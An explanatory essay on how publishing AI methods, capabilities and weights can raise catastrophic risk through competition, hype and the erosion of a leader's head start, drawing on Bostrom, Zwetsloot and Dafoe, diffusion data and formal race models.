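# How publishing AI research can raise catastrophic risk through hype, races and other structural effects

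## What is published, and what makes a risk structural

Universities and companies publish artificial intelligence (AI) research by presenting papers at conferences, posting drafts online, releasing code, announcing scores on standard tests, and sometimes giving away whole trained models. This openness lets other people check results, build on them and put them to use. The best-known risk is direct misuse, where someone deliberately uses a published finding or system to do harm. But publication can raise the danger even when every reader means well. A method that one company describes may let a competitor catch up, and an impressive result may draw in investors or unsettle a government. Developers who then hurry may leave themselves too little time to make their systems safe. The most serious concern is catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control,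 whether AI causes it or only makes it more likely.

### Kinds of disclosure

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratory of the time could have been much more open, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on its management meetings.

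Method disclosure means publishing how to do something, through algorithms, training recipes or code. Capability disclosure means publishing what a system can do, through test scores, demonstrations or evaluation results. A company can announce a record score without revealing its method. Developers can also publish a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without knowing how to make one. Developers also publish plans, forecasts and safety techniques. Releasing a product is separate from publishing research, but customers soon find out what the product can do.

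The parts of a publication can be released separately. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the trained weights of the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their own version to demonstrate that holding back the weights was futile. Drawing on this episode, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that each part of a publication helps different people. A strong scientific insight is most useful to capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, and weights help those who cannot pay for training.

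Different forms of openness also have different consequences. Bostrom worried most about open science and source code, which could tighten competition and shrink the lead that lets a careful developer pause. He thought they would do less harm in the early years, because whatever a laboratory publishes long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A project might therefore start open and close later, but if it can withdraw its openness, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits. He judged sharing safety techniques plainly good, so long as it does not give away too much else. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. He welcomed openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. He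 based these judgments on argument rather than measurement and called them tentative. He did not list model weights as a separate form of openness.

### Misuse, accident and structure

A risk from AI is structural when it arises because the technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act, and no one actor's malice or error is the main cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed looking at this kind of risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most writers divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as fake video used for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a person abused the technology or a system failed. The remedies then tend to address that step too, through measures such as ethical guidelines, restrictions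 on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culprit. They argued for also examining the conditions that shaped people's choices before that step.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions and mutual uncertainty into a general war. The trains worked as intended, and nobody abused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for proving it.

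The other case is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

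Technology can change the circumstances in which governments make decisions, as it did in 1914, and circumstances can also affect how people handle a technology, as they did at Uber. The eventual harm need not involve the technology. Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles so well that states no longer trust their nuclear forces to survive a first strike. In a crisis, even a defensively minded government might then escalate early, and the war that followed might not involve any AI.

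They also offer a test, which is whether the risk would have fallen much if one agent had behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user or replacing a careless engineer should greatly reduce the risk of an ordinary misuse or accident. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team that included Dafoe, words the test more strictly. It counts a harm as structural if it arises from the interplay of several people, organisations or AI systems and could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer intends) or one system's safety controls. The team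 left such risks out of its plan on the ground that a developer can do much less about them, since they often call for new norms or institutions.

The test's answer depends on a publication's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a laboratory considers withholding a training method that four competitors are close to finding. If it does, the method appears a few months later anyway and the competition continues much as before, so the risk is structural. If nobody else would have found the method for years, withholding it might change a great deal, and the risk depends on a single agent.

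### The trouble with the borders

The test doesn't apply cleanly even to the Uber case. An engineer who had insisted on leaving the brake on might have prevented that death, even if the same pressures had caused trouble somewhere else. One could call the crash either an accident with structural causes or a structural failure that took the form of an accident, and the definitions don't settle which. Shah and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

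*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, answers the objection by no longer treating structural risk as a category separate from misuse and accidents. It treats structure first of all as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including those two. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a given danger, and how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The pressure to publish can be a structural cause of misuse. In one of the post's examples, reputational incentives and publication requirements lead researchers to spread models, or techniques for training them, which other people then misuse.

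In a later comment, the post's author went further and called most of this abstraction unnecessary, saying that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or bad incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. This simpler account drops much of the vocabulary but keeps the idea relevant to publication, that bad incentives can cause harm even when nobody is malicious or incompetent.

Researchers also disagree about what these terms imply about blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), complained that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen, when the risk was obvious and people neglected it. Rohin Shah replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" sounds as though no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger accepted the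 point, but he thought that leaving structure out would encourage the belief that developers need only take more care, when their incentives push them towards taking less. The two positions are compatible, because a structural account explains why several firms are likely to make the same bad choice without excusing any of them.

Similar pressures can operate inside a single organisation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three historical disasters that AI developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even if they complete every safety procedure. The argument so far applies to AI companies only by analogy, though Uber's engineers, who were worried about their unit's survival, fit the pattern fairly well.

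### Does a publication help attackers or defenders?

Direct misuse is more tractable, and Shevlane and Dafoe built a framework for assessing whether a publication gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to those trying to prevent it. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it, learning it from one another or reading another paper, and whether attackers can absorb and apply it. Publication matters most to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to have produced it. The same considerations apply to defenders, along with how many people would start work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

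Disclosure works best for software flaws, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Research on enriching uranium is close to the opposite case, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. AI research often falls between the two. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this on reasoning and selected examples, not a count of cases.

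Shevlane and Dafoe expressly exclude structural risks, such as military instability and unemployment. The exclusion follows from their question, which applies only where there is an attacker. A competing laboratory that reads a paper and trains a better model is doing its ordinary work, not attacking anyone. There is also no obvious equivalent of defence, since no patch can undo a rival's progress. And races and hype (expectations that run ahead of the evidence and change what people fund, build or decide) can cause harm without anyone using the published material. A test score alone is almost useless to a criminal, but it may lead a competitor to start its next training run earlier or an investor to back a newcomer. An appendix extends the framework to careless users, including those who put other goals ahead of safety, but it still concerns what readers do with the technology described.

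Parts of the framework do apply to structural risks. The Goldilocks zone describes companies just behind the leaders as well as it describes criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same result, and advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Researchers still have to estimate what others were about to publish if they want to forecast the effect of a single paper. But the advice is sound for choosing a common rule, and it suits structural risks particularly well because one laboratory's restraint may do little to reduce them.

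### How a disclosure could end in catastrophe

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types it describes require no malice. In a "competitiveness hazard", a rival becomes stronger by learning something, as when one job applicant loses to another who knows more. A "development hazard" arises when progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing. Even without detailed instructions, showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and to succeed. The definition fits hype awkwardly because it covers only true information. An accurate result can feed an inflated belief, and investors may act on the belief rather than the result.

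The other general idea is race dynamics, meaning competition in which each developer gains by moving faster or spending less on safety because its rivals might do the same. A central concern in the 2017 journal version of Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is that openness could worsen this competition, with developers accepting more existential risk to reach advanced AI first.

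A disclosure changes what other people know or believe. That changes how much they spend, who enters the field and how fast everyone works, which affects the time and care left for safety. Disclosing a method mainly gives competitors the knowledge to do something they could not do before, while disclosing a capability mainly changes their beliefs, because they learn that they are behind or that a goal they had thought remote is within reach.

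Any step in this chain may fail. Competitors may have already known the result, or may lack the hardware to use it. Investors may have had other reasons to spend. Faster work need not mean less safety if safety research speeds up as much. Publishing can also help, because a result that makes a danger clear may lead developers to slow down, or funders to pay for protective work they would otherwise have put off.

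## How published methods speed development and shrink a leader's head start

### The recipe and the news that it works

When a laboratory publishes a method, it saves its rivals months of failed experiments. They also learn that a working method exists, though they could have learned that from a published result alone.

Knowing that an approach works is valuable because researchers spend so much time on approaches that don't. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calls the rush to copy a proven breakthrough a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that other runners soon broke once Roger Bannister had shown it was possible. Its example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having little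 public information about how it worked. Publishing the full method would presumably have shortened that delay.

### Why the lead matters more than the date

Bostrom argues that openness tightens competition because developers with the same algorithms, or even the same code, differ mainly in computing power and data. He therefore expects open development to put more developers close to the state of the art and to shrink the leader's head start.

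A short lead is dangerous if some of the safety work has to come last. Some of the controls on an advanced AI system may depend on the details of that system, and so be impossible to invent or install until the rest of it is nearly finished. Bostrom imagines that designing, building and testing these controls takes six months after the AI otherwise works. A developer with a lead of, say, eight months could pause for those six months and still be two months ahead.

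Now suppose the same developer had earlier published a training method that saved its closest rival six months of research, cutting the developer's lead to two months. If the developer pauses to work on controls, the rival catches up after two months, when four months of the work remain. A rival willing to skip that work can then move on to more powerful systems while the developer is still testing.

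In this example, a paper does harm if it makes the lead shorter than the time the leader needs to finish the control work. Cutting the lead from eight months to seven does no harm on this account, but cutting it from seven to five removes the option of a full pause, even though the second cut is only one month larger. Developers don't know in advance how long the control work will take, so they can't tell which papers will cut the lead too far. They also have to worry about rivals beyond the nearest one. Bostrom points out that a larger pool of capable competitors is more likely to include one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and is harder to bring to an agreement.

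He makes a similar argument about safety measures that reduce performance. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer in a close race may lose its lead by choosing the safe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slower AI until it found a form of control that reduced performance less, or reached an agreement that stopped others from launching faster and more dangerous systems. This may take a longer lead than a pause would, since the developer must run the slower AI until one of those things happens.

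The argument holds only if the leader would use its lead for safety. If the leader is reckless, being eight months ahead does nothing for safety, and publication might even help by letting a careful rival catch up. The argument is also weaker if developers can do most of the control work on earlier systems, before the last stage of the race. How rivals act once they are level depends on their incentives, the subject of the formal race models.

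### A model of missing ideas

Bostrom adds a model, which he calls too simple to be realistic, of how openness changes the odds between large and small groups. In it, building an advanced AI takes k undiscovered key ideas, and each idea arrives independently at a rate of r per researcher per year. A lone researcher who works for y years therefore has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding any given idea. For a group of n researchers who share everything, the probability is q = 1 − e^(−rny). Success takes all k ideas, so the lone researcher succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k, which makes the group (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

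The advantage grows quickly with the number of missing ideas. Bostrom gives no figures, so the following results assume that ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members.

| Missing ideas | Lone researcher's chance | Group's chance | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | about 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | about 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | about 293 times |

If someone publishes two of the three ideas, the group's chance rises by a factor of about 2.5, while the lone researcher's rises by a factor of about 110. Publishing all but the last idea therefore helps the smallest teams most. If the group itself found the two ideas, publishing them raises only its competitors' chances.

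In this model, ten researchers working separately are as likely to produce a winner as a team of ten when only one idea is missing. The chance that any of the ten separate researchers succeeds falls below 1% when three ideas are missing. Secrecy in the model therefore gives larger teams an advantage, while openness makes it harder to predict who will finish first.

The model leaves out computing power, which limits where it applies. Bostrom uses it for a world with plenty of hardware, where a final algorithmic insight sets off very rapid progress. If hardware is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms favours whoever owns the most machines, and someone with little hardware gains little from having the final insight.

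### Is the effect on speed really weaker?

Publication can also speed up AI development, so that a given capability arrives sooner for everyone. Bostrom accepts that this would leave less time to prepare. He also suspects that a general increase in openness would help other AI research more than safety research, because safety researchers tend to share their work anyway. But he thinks openness has a weaker effect on speed than on the leader's head start, because he expects a marginal increase in openness to change the pace of development only modestly.

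Simple arithmetic supports him on late publications. If advanced AI is ten years away and a paper brings it forward by four months, the world loses about 3% of its preparation time. If a paper near the end cuts an eight-month lead by the same four months, the leader has only four months left and can't complete six months of control work.

The ranking is less certain for earlier publications. Bostrom expected them to have little effect on the final lead, but they may still speed up the whole field in the meantime, and some papers have much more than a marginal effect.

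The obvious example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much the transformer and other ideas had improved training efficiency. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and compared the computation each needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation by less than a factor of two, and all those tested on small models together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

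The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design for processing sequences such as text, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gave a ratio of about 77.

Developers also learned how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas for how performance improves as models, data and computation grow. DeepMind researchers corrected them in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing scale of 2023, the move from LSTMs to transformers had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352, and the corrected scaling law had reduced it by a further factor of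 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains they could reconstruct.

That is a lot of progress from two published changes, but the estimate extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which scaling recipe each developer was using, so they don't claim to have shown what the correction caused.

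The transformer also helped a competitor. OpenAI built GPT-2 on this design and announced it less than two years after Google's paper. Nobody can say how long OpenAI would otherwise have needed to find something as good, but if it would have taken several years, this one paper sped up development considerably. That would not quite refute Bostrom, because he was asking about openness beyond the normal practice of the time, and publishing the transformer was normal practice. But it would suggest that his word "modest" shouldn't be applied to the practice of publishing methods as a whole.

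The same findings complicate his claim that shared methods make developers more equal. A method whose benefit grows with scale most helps developers who can afford large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of computing power more than smaller ones. Publishing such a method can narrow the gaps among the richest developers while increasing their lead over everyone else.

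### How long rivals have taken to catch up

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, traced how similar models spread. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. In May 2022, after 23 months, Meta released OPT-175B, the first deliberate replication that matched GPT-3's quality and was available for others to use.

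The difference between those lags fits Bostrom's expectation that hardware would separate developers once they shared the algorithms. Cottier's companion piece, *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), identifies access to computing power as the main obstacle. Open-source software and publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped others follow. At first they mostly made small changes to existing methods and kept the resulting models to themselves, so the capability spread among well-equipped organisations well before outsiders could download such a model.

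In September 2024, OpenAI presented results for o1, a model it trained to reason at length before answering, but did not disclose the training method. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published both the method and the weights. Epoch AI reports that several laboratories followed o1 within months, some using several times less computation. It estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation it estimates for o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

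A competitor caught up with o1 faster than anyone had caught up with GPT-3, even though OpenAI had revealed less about how o1 worked. Keeping the method secret didn't secure a long lead. It is much harder to say how much the announcement itself helped competitors, because they may already have been working on reasoning when they saw the results. The field was also much larger and richer in 2024 than in 2020, which would have shortened the lag whatever OpenAI had published.

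Smaller models then gained some of R1's abilities by training on its outputs, a technique loosely called distillation. Epoch AI describes the results for models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The largest model trained this way, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a test of competition mathematics, against 79.8% for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. This kind of copying requires the model or its outputs, so a paper alone would not have been enough.

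Besides alarming markets and governments, R1's release affected what other companies disclosed. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. One company's openness can lead competitors to release more than they had planned.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a widely cited estimate that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate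 of sixfold, but its methods produce results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold. For models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, its central estimate is ninefold.

Some of this disagreement is about what to measure. A follower who only wants to match an existing model can use shortcuts, including distillation, that don't help whoever is building the first one. One forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a high estimate for followers, though a commenter thought its figures were too high and a threefold improvement per year too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims of exponential improvement altogether, arguing that much of the work is tuning for particular hardware and model sizes, where the possible gains always have a limit. Gundlach and colleagues add that the measured rate depends heavily on which older algorithm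 is used as the baseline, and that growth in computing power may explain much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas.

None of these figures isolates the effect of publication. They include improvements that developers kept secret, and they don't show how much more slowly rivals would have advanced without one another's papers.

Estimates of growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency allow a rough calculation of how much of a lead computing power could preserve if every method were public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power, expands at the same rate and learns every new method immediately. If algorithms also become two to six times more efficient each year, the follower would reach the leader's present level in eight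 to twelve months. In principle, that leaves room for six months of control work.

### How far behind the followers are

The measured gap is shorter than that. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

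Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best systems. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, warns that such test comparisons use simple standard set-ups rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

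The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

These figures measure how far released weights trail closed products, not the effect of publishing methods. They also don't measure the lead that would decide whether the front-runner could pause, because its closest rival is usually another closed developer. Epoch AI's data suggest that this lead is very short. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out within two months of one another in early 2026, and their scores differ by about half a point, well within the margin of error. A week after Anthropic's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro moved roughly three points ahead. That may be a lead of about two months, since the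 average gap of eight points between open and closed models corresponded to four to six months.

On public evidence, the leading companies were already in something like Bostrom's dangerous case, though unreleased models could make the true leads longer. All of them had kept the weights of these models closed. Another published method might bring more developers into contention, but it could hardly stop the leader from pausing for six months, because the leader's head start already appeared too short for that.

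### Other ways for ideas to travel

One objection to blaming publication is that ideas also spread without it. Laboratories working on the same problems with similar tools often find similar answers. Researchers talk to friends at other companies or go to work for them. Epoch AI gives the example of people leaving OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company. Not publishing a method therefore doesn't keep it secret. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists some 400 questions that still need research, including how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets.

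Followers can also gain capability from a leader's products. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. It tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computation a follower needs several-fold, though probably not ten-fold. This may partly explain why the measured gap is shorter than the eight to twelve months calculated above. Anthropic could face this problem even if it published no research, because it sells access to its models.

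Companies can also learn a method by other routes, such as hiring a rival's researcher, which reduces a paper's counterfactual impact without removing it. A hire gives the method to one company, whereas a paper gives it to every company at once, including those that could never have made the hire. Publication probably matters most for developers just behind the leaders.

Computing power limits how much those developers can do with what they read. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI, and the rival would keep advancing meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that even with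 copying, they have to find out for themselves what works. Leaders can also copy from followers. Epoch concludes that smaller developers probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage through efficiency, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models.

This only partly eases the concern Bostrom raises, because a follower needs just to catch up while the leader is paused, rather than overtake a leader working at full speed.

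### Could openness slow investment?

Publication might also slow development if a law or custom forces every developer to be more open, a case Bostrom distinguishes from a developer choosing openness. Companies pay for research partly because new ideas give them an advantage over competitors. If they must share every idea, they earn less from each one and may spend less on research.

He gives several reasons why investment might not fall. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a short monopoly. Companies also do research to understand what others publish and to attract the best researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish. Sharing reduces duplicated work and, if it replaces patents, legal costs. He concludes that forced openness could either raise or lower the pace of progress, while voluntary openness about basic research would plausibly raise it. However, a 2003 economic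 model by Gilles Saint-Paul describes an exception to the voluntary case, where philanthropic research displaces so much private innovation that growth falls.

If forced openness did reduce investment, advanced AI would arrive later, leaving more time for general preparation. But developers would still have the same algorithms and the leader's advantage would still be small, so the world would lose the chance to pause at the end. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the safety work has to wait for the finished system.

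Companies might also redirect their spending instead of reducing it. Bostrom notes that an innovator can profit from a freely shared idea by owning something the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company does when a new technique lets it extract more from its own deposits. An AI developer could profit in the same way by owning a large stock of chips. A rule that made algorithms free to use could therefore encourage developers to compete harder for computing power, which would restore some of the leader's advantage and might bring advanced AI sooner.

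## What rivals do when they learn each other's capabilities: the formal models

When a company announces a strong test result, its competitors learn roughly where they stand, even if the company keeps its method secret. A competitor that finds it is close behind may cut safety work to get ahead, while one that finds it is far behind may decide that hurrying is pointless. Several researchers have modeled mathematically which reaction matters more, and their answers depend on what they assume about the race.

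### A race decided in one move

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In it, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team is given a random capability x between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, wins, so more safety always means a lower score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

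Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The range of capabilities, m, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. Going from full safety to none adds 1 to a team's score. If m is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat a fully safe team of the highest capability by giving up all its safety. If m is 2, a weak team often can't catch up however reckless it is.

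Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/m. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore εse/m. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added chance of disaster in races the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when s = m/(en). If m/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

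Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team is likely to win, so it can choose more safety. If safety is proportional to capability, so that s = ax, then a team of capability x wins with probability (x/m)^(n−1). Cutting its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − a) higher than its own, which raises its chance of winning by ε(n−1)x^(n−2)/((1−a)m^(n−1)). Multiplying this increase by se gives the benefit of the cut. Setting that benefit equal to the expected loss from lower safety, ε(x/m)^(n−1), gives ea(n−1) = 1 − a. The teams therefore choose s = x/K, where K = e(n−1) + 1, capped at complete safety.

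If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. The runner-up can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to challenge the leader as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

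Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the probability of disaster in each case.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − m/(en) if m < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nm/((n+1)K) if m < K; otherwise K^n/((n+1)m^n) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − m/(e(n+1)) if m < e; otherwise 1 − m/(e(n+1)) + (m−e)^(n+1)/(e(n+1)m^n) |

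### Publicity can raise or lower the risk

The formulas give the following results for two teams.

| Enmity e | Range m | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |

With e = 1 and m = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Under private information, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3. Under public information, the leader's safety equals its gap over the runner-up, up to a maximum of 1. The gap also averages 2/3, but any gap beyond 1 adds no safety, so races with large gaps don't fully offset those with small ones. The risk is zero in the quarter of races where the gap is at least 1, and averages 56% in the rest.

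With e = 0.5 and m = 0.5, publicity lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. Capability matters so little here that even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 1/3 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. Publicity lets a team with a clear lead choose a higher level.

Raising m to 2 while keeping enmity at 0.5 makes publicity harmful again. For two teams with that enmity, the switch comes when m is about 1.67. Armstrong and colleagues explain why publicity looks worse as capability becomes more important. When teams know only their own capability, a risky winner must be weak, so every team must be weak, and this quickly becomes rare as m grows. When capabilities are public, a risky winner requires only that the top two teams be close in capability, which becomes rare more slowly.

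The number of teams often matters more than whether they know each other's capabilities. With e = 1 and m = 2, going from two teams to five doubles the risk under private information, from 33% to 67%, and with five teams public information is hardly any worse. A paper that brings three new competitors into such a race would do much more harm than one that only reveals who is ahead. Under private information, however, adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. With e = 0.5 and m = 4, going from two teams to five reduces it slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

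Enmity also has a large effect on risk. With two teams, m = 2 and public information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build trust, and they warn that secrecy can hinder this. If publishing halved enmity, the benefit would outweigh the harm of publicity in the same race. But enmity is an input to the model, so the model can't show whether publishing would have that effect.

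### Which comparison fits a decision to publish

"No information" is the safest case in every row of the table, but a laboratory deciding whether to publish can't choose it, because it means that teams don't know even their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead there. A leading developer today has test results for its own models whether or not it publishes, so the comparison between private and public information describes its decision better.

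Some publications may still move other teams from complete ignorance to knowing their own capabilities. The published scaling laws, for example, helped companies forecast what they could achieve with their own money and chips. With e = 1 and m = 2, the risk rises from zero to a third when teams learn their own capabilities, which is four times the further increase when they also learn each other's. In this model, a general finding about how AI progress works could therefore be more dangerous than an announcement about one company's progress.

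Developers can't keep their capabilities fully private either, because competitors can test one another's released models. The leading developers of early 2026 could already see from public test scores that they were close in capability, so another published score for a released model would have told them little. The formal model applies more naturally to announcements about unreleased systems.

Another difficulty is that the formulas average over all the races that chance might produce, whereas a real developer knows something about the race it is in. With e = 1, a leader that revealed a gap of 1 would remove the risk, while one that revealed a gap of 0.1 would leave a 90% risk. Developers could announce only large leads, but competitors would then learn to interpret silence as a sign that the race was close.

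### When the better team may still lose

In the model so far, the highest score always wins. Research involves more luck than that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but lets the weaker performer win sometimes. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher than its rival's by x wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−dx)). This is a logistic contest function, and d is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely a small advantage wins it.

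A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if d is 1, 77% if d is 6 and 98% if d is 20. As d grows without limit, the model approaches the two-team version of the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulation with m = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private once d passes 6. The difference can be small, since at these values the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49% in both cases when the better performer always wins.

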